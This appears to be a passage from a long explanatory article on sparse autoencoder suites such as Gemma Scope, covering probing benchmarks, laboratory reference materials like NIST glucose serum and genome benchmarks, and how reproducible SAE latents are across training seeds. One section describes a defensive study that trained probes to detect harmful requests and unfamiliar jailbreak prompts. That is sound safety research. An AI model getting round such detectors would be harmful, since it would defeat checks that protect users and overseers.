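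Individual papers are better evidence that outside groups run the released files. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) builds on Gemma Scope 2. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) proposes a new way to train SAEs and reports scores for both its own SAEs and Gemma Scope checkpoints. The suites are also used in teaching. According to Google DeepMind, the ARENA course for AI safety engineers used the 2024 Gemma Scope release and was due to switch to Gemma Scope 2.

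### Gemma Scope against ordinary classifiers

Two studies from 2025 tested whether Gemma Scope helps with a practical task. Both used probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations to detect some property of the text. If latents correspond to concepts, a probe trained on a few of them should work with less data, or worse data, than one trained on thousands of raw activation values.

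Kantamneni and colleagues assembled 113 datasets of yes-or-no tasks, which ranged from simple ones, such as whether a text mentions a living room, to hard ones, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. Two of the five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, had also worked on Gemma Scope, so the team had no obvious reason to want the suite to fail.

They ran Gemma 2 9B on each text, took the layer 20 activation at the last token, and encoded it with an SAE. They then measured how much each latent $i$ differed between the two classes:

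$$d_i = \left|\, \bar{z}_i^{\text{yes}} - \bar{z}_i^{\text{no}} \,\right|$$

Here $\bar{z}_i^{\text{yes}}$ is the average value of latent $i$ over the training texts with the answer yes, and $\bar{z}_i^{\text{no}}$ is the average over those with the answer no. They trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents with the largest differences. For comparison, they trained five ordinary methods on the raw activations: logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

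With so many probes, an SAE probe would score best on some datasets by luck. To guard against this, the team considered a hypothetical practitioner who picks whichever method scores best on validation data, and compared that practitioner's score on unseen test data with and without SAE probes among the options. They called this test the "quiver of arrows". Suppose the best ordinary method scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.88. The practitioner would switch to the SAE probe, and their test score would fall by 0.01.

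The results on the real data were similar. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. The team had expected SAEs to do better under harder conditions, so they cut the training set to as few as two examples and varied the share of positives from 5% to 95%. SAE probes gave no meaningful average gain in either case. When up to half of the training labels were wrong, validation scores were no longer a reliable way to choose a probe, so the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that it did no better.

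SAE probes also often did worse than logistic regression on eight datasets where the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. For example, the living-room latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English test sentences, but only 0.64 after the team translated the prompts into French. When they checked the phrase in 15 other languages, the latent was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and the French translation did not activate it at all. The latent had learned an English expression, but its label, "mentions of living rooms", does not specify the language.

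### Why an earlier result looked better

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes. They used each latent's highest value across all the tokens in a prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues at first used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic method on 60 of their datasets, SAE probes beat last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%.

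The baselines had no way to use the earlier tokens, however, so the team gave them one. Their new probe computes

$$\sum_t \text{softmax}_t(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{q})\;(\mathbf{x}_t \cdot \mathbf{v})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the raw activation at token $t$. Training sets the vector $\mathbf{q}$, which decides how much each token counts, and the vector $\mathbf{v}$, which scores it. With this probe among the baselines, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. Anthropic's comparison had also pooled its baseline, but by taking the maximum of each raw number separately, which Kantamneni and colleagues found works poorly.

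The SAEs did better as a tool for inspecting data. One latent in a million-latent Gemma Scope SAE seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, and it often differed from the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences marked as grammatical or not. Many of those labels turned out to be wrong. The majority vote of three language models differed from the labels on 25% of 1,000 sampled sentences. On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the same faulty labels. But the team also found bad labels by checking the sentences where logistic regression's predictions didn't match the labels. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, Kantamneni and Engels write that Neuronpedia and the rest of the existing SAE infrastructure made such discoveries considerably easier.

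### Detecting harmful requests

The second study came from Google DeepMind's own interpretability team. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether probes could detect harmful intent in user prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to make a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. They worked at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 1,014 for validation. Another 3,850 prompts came from different datasets and used jailbreaks absent from training. The test set also included prompts that contain a harmful request but ask for something innocent, such as synonyms for its key words.

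A linear probe on the raw activations had an AUC of 1.0 in training and validation and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE latent could not fit the training set. An SAE probe with about 20 latents fit the training set and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but was distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite because they expected a probe on a few meaningful latents to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

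One possible explanation was that Gemma Scope's chat SAEs had never been trained on chat responses. Smith and colleagues therefore trained the SAEs further on conversations, which closed about half of the gap. They also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions instead of its latents. On unfamiliar prompts, probes on the original SAE's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than probes on the raw activations, and probes on a retrained SAE's reconstructions scored 0.039 lower. The reconstructions had lost some of the information needed for the task, so a better choice of latents could not have recovered all of it.

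Here too, the latents helped the team find problems in the data. In an early version of the dataset, a latent for question marks was among the best predictors because all the questions were in the harmless half. The team removed such patterns before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

The study and similar results elsewhere led the team to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though the team still expected SAEs to help in exploring puzzling behaviour. About nine months later, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 and repeated that SAE research was no longer a priority, but said it hoped the suite would be useful to others.

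### Replies and retests

SAE proponents reply that these studies tested SAEs on the wrong task. *Position* (2025) accepts that SAEs may do worse on concepts that researchers can name in advance, but recommends them for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. Unlike a probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples of what it detects. This objection fairly limits what the two studies can show. Someone replying in the comments under *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* grants that the results matter little to people who want SAEs only for discovery, but had hoped that SAEs would be more broadly useful.

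One commenter on the same post argued that even an ideal SAE, with a perfect latent for every feature in the model, might do worse in such a comparison, because the task may not match any small set of features. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of harmful intent. The commenter also objected to using one layer for every task, because a concept might have its own latent at layer 12 but be spread across many latents at layer 20, which would hurt a probe with 16 latents more than one that can combine thousands of numbers. The person who replied under the post conceded the point in principle but expected it to make little difference.

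*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a way to test the first objection. It builds artificial activations from known features and uses probes to detect those same features, a task at which an ideal SAE would excel. The best SAE had an F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, of about 0.88, while logistic regression on the raw activations scored 0.974. The logistic regression score covers only the 4,096 most common features, and real activations may be organised differently. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the true features in the team's own artificial data. Poorly matched tasks are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

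Newer SAEs have narrowed the gap on some tests. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) trained SAEs that first pass activations through a learned linear map, then compared them with Gemma Scope SAEs and raw activations from Gemma 2 2B. Their SAEs did better than both on SAEBench, a public set of SAE tests, but they describe the gains on the 113 datasets from Kantamneni and colleagues as marginal. They also say that improved SAEs have answered the earlier objections, which is a stronger claim than those gains support.

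The clearest positive result uses the same dictionary as the living-room example. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* tries to pair mathematical statements in one formal language with their counterparts in another, giving rarer latents more weight. It measures success by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right match always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

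| Task | Model | Text matching | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | Gemma 2 9B | 0.825 | 0.912 | 0.961 |
| Lean 4 to Isabelle | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.825 | 0.942 | 0.976 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | Gemma 2 9B | 0.615 | 0.210 | 0.661 |
| Lean 4 to Metamath | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.615 | 0.646 | 0.787 |

The latents do best in every row. Their large margin over Gemma's raw activations on Metamath is mostly due to how badly the raw activations did, since plain text matching came within 0.05 of the SAE. This task also needs no labelled examples of a concept, which fits the proponents' view of where SAEs are useful.

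### What outsiders could check

Anyone can download the L0 114 dictionary, run the French for "living room" through it, and see whether latent 122774 stays inactive. Because the matching study used the same file, its success and the failures in probing must be due to the task and the comparison methods, not to different dictionaries. Llama Scope also let Kantamneni and colleagues repeat their core tests on Llama 3.1 8B without training a dictionary for it. Their 113 datasets have since become shared material too. The *natural gradient flow* paper and Noroozi and colleagues both scored new SAEs on them.

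Kantamneni and colleagues could not settle their disagreement with Anthropic using the shared files, because they had no access to the one dataset Anthropic used. They suspected it was one of the few on which SAE probes perform best, but could not confirm this. Outsiders also cannot fully check Google DeepMind's study, because some of its unfamiliar prompts came from an internal chat training set.

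Researchers who share a dictionary must also decide which baselines make a fair comparison. When Kantamneni and colleagues allowed a choice between last-token and pooled probes for both the SAEs and the baselines, the SAE win rate fell from 19.6% to 8.7%, although the SAEs were unchanged. Lamsiyah and colleagues found the same difficulty when they compared this study with one that favoured SAE classifiers on Gemma models. The second study had used last-token baselines, but both studies had examined pooling, so pooling alone could not explain the disagreement. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that researchers would need to match the model, data, feature selection and classifier before attributing the disagreement to the baselines.

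## What do reference materials do in laboratory science?

A laboratory that measures blood glucose can buy frozen serum whose glucose content another institution has carefully measured. If the laboratory's own result disagrees with the stated content, something is probably wrong with its method. Such a serum is a reference material. It is useful because its copies are uniform, it is stable over time, its stated value comes with an uncertainty, and there is evidence that it behaves like the things people want to measure. These are also the properties to look for in a public SAE suite.

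### The definitions

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology's international vocabulary of metrology (the science of measurement) defines a *reference material* as a material that is sufficiently homogeneous and stable in specified properties and has been established to be fit for its intended use. *Reference materials* (2015), a guide from the International Organization for Standardization, uses nearly the same wording and calls a material a candidate until it has been tested for these requirements. One batch can be a reference material for one property and a candidate for another.

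The property need not be a quantity. JCGM gives a colour chart and a DNA compound with a specified sequence as examples.

A certified reference material must also have a certificate from an authoritative body, according to JCGM's entry for the term. The certificate gives at least one property value, with its uncertainty and traceability, all obtained by valid procedures.

JCGM allows any reference material, even one without an assigned value, to be used for checking precision, which is how closely repeated measurements agree. Only a material with an assigned value can be used for calibration or for checking trueness, which is how close the average of many measurements comes to the right answer. A laboratory that measures the same uncertified serum every morning can notice that Tuesday's result is higher than Monday's, but it can't tell which is right.

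The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has issued some materials with a report of investigation instead of a certificate. One of their purposes, according to NIST definitions archived in 2012, is to assure investigators in different laboratories that they are all studying the same material.

### Inside a certificate

NIST's *Standard Reference Material 965b Glucose in Frozen Human Serum* is the certificate for a pack of eight glass ampoules, two at each of four glucose levels. The material's certification ended on 31 December 2024, and NIST released the successor, 965c, in March 2025. Bayless, Davis and colleagues (2025) describe the testing of the new batch in *Certification of Standard Reference Material 965c Glucose in Frozen Human Serum*.

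Every buyer gets different ampoules, so a single certificate can cover them only if their contents are the same, a property called homogeneity. NIST ordered 6,000 ampoules at each level and required the contractor to blend the serum so that glucose varied by no more than 1% from sample to sample. Bayless and colleagues measured 78 samples from boxes spread across the filling order and found no trend from the first box to the last. Samples from different ampoules differed about as much as repeat samples from one ampoule, which suggests that most of the scatter came from the measurement. But single measurements had a relative standard deviation of roughly 1.5% to 2.3%, so a 1% difference between two particular ampoules would have been hard to detect.

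Stability means that the property keeps its value within stated limits, for a stated time and under stated storage conditions. NIST allowed 965b to be stored at −20 °C for up to a week and required −50 °C or colder for longer storage. The certificate lapses early if anyone contaminates or modifies the serum. NIST promised to monitor the material and notify buyers of any substantive change, and it changed the expiry date during the life of the batch. Based on earlier batches, Bayless and colleagues expect the glucose in 965c to stay stable for at least ten years. They plan to evaluate its stability again within a year of the expiry date.

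The assigned value comes from a method that few hospital laboratories would use for routine work. NIST weighs a solution of glucose made with heavy carbon atoms into a weighed portion of serum. Heavy and ordinary glucose behave almost identically during preparation, so any loss affects both in the same proportion, but a mass spectrometer can separate them. The glucose content $w$, in milligrams per gram of serum, is

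$$w = \frac{A}{A_{\text{IS}}} \cdot \frac{m_{\text{IS}}}{m} \cdot \frac{1}{R}$$

where $A$ and $A_{\text{IS}}$ are the signals from ordinary and heavy glucose, $m_{\text{IS}}$ is the mass of heavy-glucose solution added, and $m$ is the mass of serum. The response factor $R$ comes from running the same procedure on solutions of known glucose content. For one sample of 965b at the second level, Bayless and colleagues had a signal ratio of 1.03463, masses of 0.19916 g and 0.24406 g, and a response factor of 1.1236. The result is 0.7514 mg/g.

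Those solutions of known content contain another NIST material, a glucose powder with a certified purity of 99.6%. The serum result therefore depends on the powder's certificate, which links the result to the International System of Units. JCGM's entry on *metrological traceability* describes this link as a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations, each of which adds to the uncertainty. JCGM also cautions that traceability does not guarantee that the uncertainty is small enough for the job or that no mistakes were made.

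NIST certifies the second level of 965b at 75.56 ± 1.06 mg/dL. The 1.06 is an expanded uncertainty. To calculate it, NIST combines the known sources of error into one standard uncertainty and multiplies that by a factor, usually close to 2, to reach about 95% confidence. Measurements from a second laboratory can narrow the range. For the corresponding level of 965c, NIST obtained 0.934 ± 0.034 mg/g, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), using a different method, obtained 0.938 ± 0.014 mg/g. The combined value is 0.937 ± 0.012 mg/g.

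Uncertainty figures cover only the errors that somebody thought to include. When Bayless and colleagues measured the density of the serum, their results scattered about three times as much as they had predicted from their list of error sources. They suspected that they had underestimated the error in weighing.

### Checking a method for bias

NIST had assigned the value of 965b with an older procedure that involved hazardous chemicals and an overnight wait. Bayless and colleagues wanted a quicker procedure for 965c and first tried it on 965b. Their three results at the second level were 0.7514, 0.7443 and 0.7423 mg/g, which average 0.7460. At a density of about 1.023 g/mL (the figure for 965c), that is 76.3 mg/dL, about 0.7 mg/dL above the certified value of 75.56.

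The certificate has no rule for deciding whether 0.7 is too much. A common convention treats a method as unbiased, as far as the test can show, if

$$\left|\bar{x} - x_{\text{cert}}\right| \le 2\sqrt{u_{\text{lab}}^2 + u_{\text{cert}}^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the laboratory's average, $x_{\text{cert}}$ is the certified value, and each $u$ is a standard uncertainty. NIST's expanded uncertainty of 1.06 corresponds to a $u_{\text{cert}}$ of about 0.53. The three results have a standard deviation of about 0.49 mg/dL, and dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ gives a $u_{\text{lab}}$ of 0.28. The right-hand side is then 1.2, so the test finds no bias. (With only three results the multiplier should be somewhat larger than 2, which would widen the limit further.)

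Suppose a hospital laboratory measures the same serum ten times and gets an average of 78.9 mg/dL with a standard deviation of 1.9. Its $u_{\text{lab}}$ is 0.6 and the limit is 1.6. The average is 3.3 above the certified value, which exceeds the limit, so the laboratory should conclude that its method reads about 4% high at this concentration. It would need to measure the other three levels to find out whether the error is the same for low and high glucose.

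If the ten measurements had the same average but a standard deviation of 6, the limit would rise to 3.9 and the method would pass. The comparison favours imprecise methods unless the laboratory also sets a maximum acceptable scatter, which the serum does not provide.

### When the material behaves differently from real samples

The hospital's conclusion also depends on its analyser responding to the NIST serum as it does to patients' serum. Metrologists call this commutability. Miller (2019), in *Understanding and Implementing Commutability*, explains that equal amounts of the substance in the reference material and in patients' samples should produce equal responses on different measuring systems. To test this, researchers measure the reference material and many patient samples with two procedures, then plot the results against each other. If the material is commutable, its point falls along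 the same line as the patients' points. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) defines the property by the same comparison in its entry *commutability of a reference material*.

NIST warns in the 965b certificate that the serum may not be commutable in every routine glucose test, because the manufacturer had modified it to reach the target concentrations. NIST knew of no such problem with earlier batches. Bayless and colleagues later ran 965b on a small commercial analyser, which read the third level somewhat high and the highest level quite low. They suggest that the diluted or spiked serum, or its antibiotic preservative, may have affected the analyser. They did not run patient samples alongside, so their results don't rule out a bias in the analyser itself.

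The distinction matters because the two explanations call for opposite responses. Suppose an analyser reads patients' glucose correctly but reads the reference serum 5% low. If a technician adjusts the analyser to match the certificate, every patient's result will be about 5% too high, even though the certified value and the traceability chain behind it are correct.

A material is therefore commutable only for particular measuring systems. Camara, Cas and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendations for assessing commutability part 3*, consider a material fit for purpose only for the systems on which someone has shown it to be commutable. If a material fails this test with a procedure, they advise examining the procedure's calibration model before blaming the material.

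### The human reference genome

The human reference genome is also a shared reference, but it has no certified value for a laboratory to match. It is a written DNA sequence assembled from a small number of donors, mostly from one person. Sequencing machines typically read a person's DNA in short fragments, and software finds where each fragment fits best on the reference. Each position on the reference has a number, so researchers in different countries can report a location in the same way.

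Coordinates in the human reference genome depend on the version. The Genome Reference Consortium, the international group that maintains the sequence, released GRCh37 in 2009 and GRCh38 in 2013. Factor V Leiden, a variant that raises the risk of blood clots, is at position 169,519,049 of chromosome 1 in GRCh37 and at 169,549,811 in GRCh38. A reader given a position without a version number may look in the wrong place. Between major versions, the consortium issues patches that add or correct sequence without changing existing chromosome coordinates.

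A reference genome's coordinates can work well even where its sequence differs from a typical person's. GRCh37, for example, has the risk variant of the factor V gene. Analysis software usually lists only the places where a person differs from the reference, so it may list nothing there for someone with two copies of the risk variant, while listing a difference for someone without it. GRCh38 has the common version, which reverses both results.

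Matching fragments to the reference can also bias results. Each letter that differs from the reference is a mismatch, and the software may misplace or discard a fragment with several mismatches close together. It then undercounts variants that the reference lacks. *A draft human pangenome reference* (Liao, Asri and colleagues, 2023) describes an alternative built from the genomes of 47 people. Using it with short fragments reduced errors in finding small variants by 34% compared with methods based on GRCh38. A large share of those errors had therefore come from the choice of reference and the methods built around it. Every laboratory using GRCh38 shared these sources of error, so agreement between the laboratories would not have revealed the errors.

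### Genome in a Bottle

A laboratory that wants to find out how many variants it misses needs DNA whose variants are already known. NIST sells such DNA, from large batches of cells from a few individuals. The Genome in a Bottle consortium, which NIST hosts, publishes a list of each person's variants, compiled from several sequencing technologies, and marks the regions of the genome where it considers the list reliable.

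A laboratory sequences the DNA with its usual procedure and compares the variants it finds with the list. Suppose the list has 3,000 variants in the regions of interest, and the laboratory finds 2,970 of them along with 15 that are not on the list. It has missed 1% of the real variants, and about 0.5% of the variants it reported are false. These error rates cover only the marked regions, which leave out some of the most repetitive and difficult parts of the genome, so a method that does well on the benchmark can still do badly in those parts.

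The benchmark lists use the coordinates of the reference genome to record where each variant is. A laboratory can then check its results against the lists to see whether it has found those variants.

| | Glucose serum | Human reference genome | Genome in a Bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What laboratories share** | Ampoules from one batch | A sequence with numbered positions | DNA from one batch of cells, and a list of its variants |
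| **Main use** | Checking a measured concentration | Naming and finding positions | Counting missed and false variants |
| **Answer to compare with** | Certified concentration | None | Variant list for part of the genome |
| **How it changes** | New batch, new certificate | New version, new coordinates | Revised list for the same DNA |

### Written methods and outside checks

The word "standard" makes it easy to confuse a material with a method. GlobalSpec's *Analytical Measurement Terminology* notes that an analyst may use it for the quality of the work, a prepared solution or a written procedure. A certified serum is a standard in the sense of a material to measure, not a written procedure.

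In the 965b certificate, NIST tells users to thaw the serum at room temperature, swirl it gently and use it immediately. These steps protect the serum so that its certified value still applies when the measurement begins. The certificate does not cover how a hospital should prepare patients' blood, run its analyser or decide whether a day's results are good enough to report.

In the written method that Bayless and colleagues used, the analyst adds 1.5 mL of ice-cold ethanol to each tube, puts it in a freezer at −20 °C for 15 minutes and centrifuges it for 10 minutes. The analyst then heats part of the liquid with another chemical in an oven at 70 °C for half an hour and washes it twice with chloroform. Another laboratory could change any of these steps and still be measuring the same certified serum. The CDC followed a different procedure, and its results agreed closely with NIST's, which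 is evidence for both.

Someone also has to decide how much error is tolerable. US rules for clinical laboratories accept a glucose result in proficiency testing if it is within 6 mg/dL or 8% of the target, whichever is greater. The hospital whose result was 3.3 mg/dL too high would pass, even though comparison with the certificate had revealed a bias. Both conclusions are reasonable, because a detectable error may be too small to affect a patient's treatment. The 8% limit is a judgement about medical need and can't be derived from measurements of the serum.

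In proficiency testing, an outside organisation sends the same samples to many laboratories and compares their results. This tests each laboratory's whole operation, including its staff. The laboratories aren't told the right answers, whereas a laboratory that compares itself with a certified material knows the answer in advance. Accreditation adds an inspection by an independent body, which checks whether the laboratory has suitable procedures, follows them and employs competent people.

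Metrologists treat calibration, measurement procedure and technical competence as separate requirements. JCGM reports that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, an association of accreditation bodies, looks for an unbroken chain of calibrations, a documented measurement procedure and accredited technical competence. NIST likewise lists reference materials, test methods, proficiency materials and laboratory accreditation as separate services.

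Courts also consider written standards when they screen scientific testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested that federal judges ask whether a theory or technique is testable, whether it has been peer reviewed, and whether scientists generally accept it. It said judges should ordinarily also consider a technique's known or potential error rate and "the existence and maintenance of standards controlling the technique's operation". As an example of such standards, the Court cited an earlier case in which a professional organisation had a standard for identifying voices from sound spectrograms. An expert who can show only that the laboratory owned a certified material has not shown that such standards were in place, because the judge also needs to know what rules the analyst followed and whether anyone enforced them. However, the Court declined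 to make its list a definitive checklist, so a technique without such standards is not automatically inadmissible.

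## Would a second training run give the same dictionary?

If Google retrained one of its SAEs on the same text from a different seed, some latents would reappear and others would not. A claim about a latent that only one run produces may be true of that run and not of the language model. Copies of a published dictionary don't vary, because every download is the same file, so they don't need the kind of test NIST ran on dozens of samples to show that its ampoules of serum were alike.

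Published estimates of how many latents two runs share range from 30% to 94%. Much of that spread comes from the type and size of the SAE, and some from the rule for deciding whether two latents match.

### Matching the latents

Shuffling an SAE's latents doesn't change what it computes, as long as the encoder and decoder are shuffled the same way. Two runs could therefore learn identical dictionaries and still look unrelated if researchers compared latents by index, so they have to pair up the latents first.

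The usual measure for this is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between two directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j}{\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert\,\lVert \mathbf{d}_j \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In a space of several hundred dimensions, the similarity of two random directions is almost always close to 0.

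Suppose two runs, A and B, each learn three latents in a three-dimensional space. The table gives their decoder directions and the similarity of every pair.

| | B1 (0, 0.8, 0.6) | B2 (0.96, 0, 0.28) | B3 (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A1 (1, 0, 0)** | 0 | 0.96 | 0.8 |
| **A2 (0, 1, 0)** | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **A3 (0, 0, 1)** | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0 |

Latents with the same number have a similarity of 0, so comparing them by number would find nothing in common. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) instead uses the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Of the six possible pairings, the best is A1 with B2, A2 with B3 and A3 with B1, with a total similarity of 0.96 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.16. With a threshold of 0.7, only A1 counts as shared, or one latent in three.

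A simpler rule matches each latent to its nearest neighbour and allows two latents to have the same one. A2's nearest neighbour is B1, at 0.8, so this rule counts two of the three latents as shared. The Hungarian algorithm did not pair A2 with B1 because that would have left A3 with B3, at 0. Such conflicts are rare in real dictionaries, and Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same share of matches from both rules.

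The 0.7 threshold is fairly loose, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees, at which only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Paulo and Belrose made their test stricter by pairing the encoder directions as well. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings and both similarities reached 0.7.

Besides direction, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) considers whether two latents are active on the same text and whether removing them changes the model's output in the same way. The paper proves that comparing direction and comparing activity can give opposite answers, even in SAEs that reconstruct every activation perfectly. For example, two latents could have the same direction while one is active only in news reports and the other only in fiction.

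A latent can also partly match another. Suvorikova and colleagues give each latent a weight, which is its share of the dictionary's average squared activation, and then look for the most efficient way to move all the weight in one dictionary onto the other. In two runs on a tiny model trained on children's stories, they found a pair of latents that both respond to "mom", "dad" and "my". Almost all of the first latent's weight (98.75%) went to the second, but this made up only 54.76% of the weight the second received. The second latent seems to cover what the first covers and more, which a yes-or-no match would not show.

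### Two runs, or nine, on the same text

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. Most pairs of latents were either close copies or poor matches, so a slightly different threshold for counting a match would probably not have changed that figure much.

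For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%. Both authors work at EleutherAI, whose public Llama dictionaries have the same width, so this is probably the best available estimate of how much those dictionaries depend on their seed.

They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia and compared all nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 58% chance of going unmatched in each comparison, only about 1% would go unmatched in all eight, so the failures are concentrated in particular latents. The share of unmatched latents fell more and more slowly as runs were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Some latents would apparently remain unique however many times the training was repeated.

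Some of these one-off latents are interpretable. One is active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model using its label to pick out the right passages scored 0.865 out of 1. The latent it was paired with in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to something else. A researcher who found this latent in a public suite could not tell from its label that another run might lack it.

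Paulo and Belrose found that overlap fell when the dictionary was wider or more latents could be active at once, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty also shared more latents between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same level of sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller ReLU SAEs, reported that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is one useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a list of the features the model really uses.

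### The seed behind Gemma Scope

While writing their paper, Paulo and Belrose learned through personal communication with Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope had started from the same seed.

The seed matters for a study by Balagansky and colleagues, who used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents in adjacent layers of Gemma 2. A good match between layers 12 and 13 would suggest that a feature persists from one layer to the next. But two SAEs with the same shape and seed start training with the same random directions, and adjacent layers of the residual stream have similar activations because each layer only adds to the running total. SAEs that start with the same directions and train on similar data may well learn similar latents, even where a different seed would have led to different ones. Some of the matches could therefore come from the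 seed rather than from Gemma. Paulo and Belrose think the positive results probably do depend on the seed, though they did not test this.

Later work on GPT-2 offers some evidence that cross-layer matches can be real. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, including Balagansky, trained 21 SAEs at each layer and measured how often each latent reappeared across seeds. Latents that reappeared in nearly every run were much more likely to have a match in the next layer than those that almost never did. A shared seed is a poor explanation for the matches of latents that appear regardless of seed. This doesn't settle how many of the Gemma Scope matches were genuine.

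If a latent appears in every sparsity variant of a Gemma Scope SAE, that is only weak evidence that it would appear again with a new seed, because all the variants were trained with the same seed. Gemma Scope alone can't show whether another run would produce a latent that activates on the English phrase "living room" but not on its French equivalent.

Starting dictionaries from the same weights can be useful for comparing them. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues started each chat dictionary from the finished base dictionary, partly so that researchers could compare the two directly. Agreement between the two is therefore built in, and is weak evidence of what independent training would find.

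### What changes with the size of the dictionary?

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether some width yields the right dictionary. A canonical set of latents, in their sense, would be unique and complete, and none of its latents would break down into simpler ones. SAELens uses "canonical" in a much weaker sense, for default settings.

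Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart with a decoder similarity above 0.7. This is the high end of the published range, and it comes from the type of SAE that Paulo and Belrose found to be more stable. They also compared only decoder directions, which is an easier test to pass.

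To compare SAEs of different widths, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching. If a latent in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one, they added it and measured the reconstruction error again. If it did have one, adding it would have represented the same information twice, so they replaced the related latents in the smaller SAE with those from the larger one.

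The 1,536-latent SAE had 657 latents whose similarity to every latent in the smallest SAE, which had 768, was below 0.7. One was active on the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent was active, reconstruction error rose by 0.59 for the smaller SAE and 0.29 for the larger one. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE cut its error by almost 10%. Smaller dictionaries therefore miss some information entirely instead of describing it more coarsely.

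Larger dictionaries have a different problem, which arises because training penalizes each active latent. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square by activating "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can give every combination its own latent, so a blue square activates one latent instead of two. The second dictionary is sparser, but it has no latent for "blue".

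Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. It approximated each of the 49,152 directions using about four entries from a dictionary of 2,304. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, however, so the parts missed almost half of what distinguishes these latents.

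They repeated the stitching on two Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents. The wider SAE again had latents that captured something the narrower one missed, but the similarity threshold separating new latents from redundant ones was about 0.4 instead of 0.7. A threshold that suits one pair of dictionaries can evidently be too strict for another, which is a reason to be careful with any single figure for overlap.

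Leask and colleagues found that latents with similar directions usually had similar activity. In pairs of GPT-2 latents with a decoder similarity above 0.5, one latent's activity explained 87% of the variance in the other's. The complete disagreement that Suvorikova and colleagues proved possible is therefore probably uncommon among close matches.

### A case for persistent latents

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about larger dictionaries. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few features from a fixed list. They prove that, under certain conditions, a dictionary too small to hold the whole list will still recover the most common features, and larger dictionaries will keep those and add rarer ones. If the assumption and conditions hold, many latents in a small SAE should also appear in every larger one.

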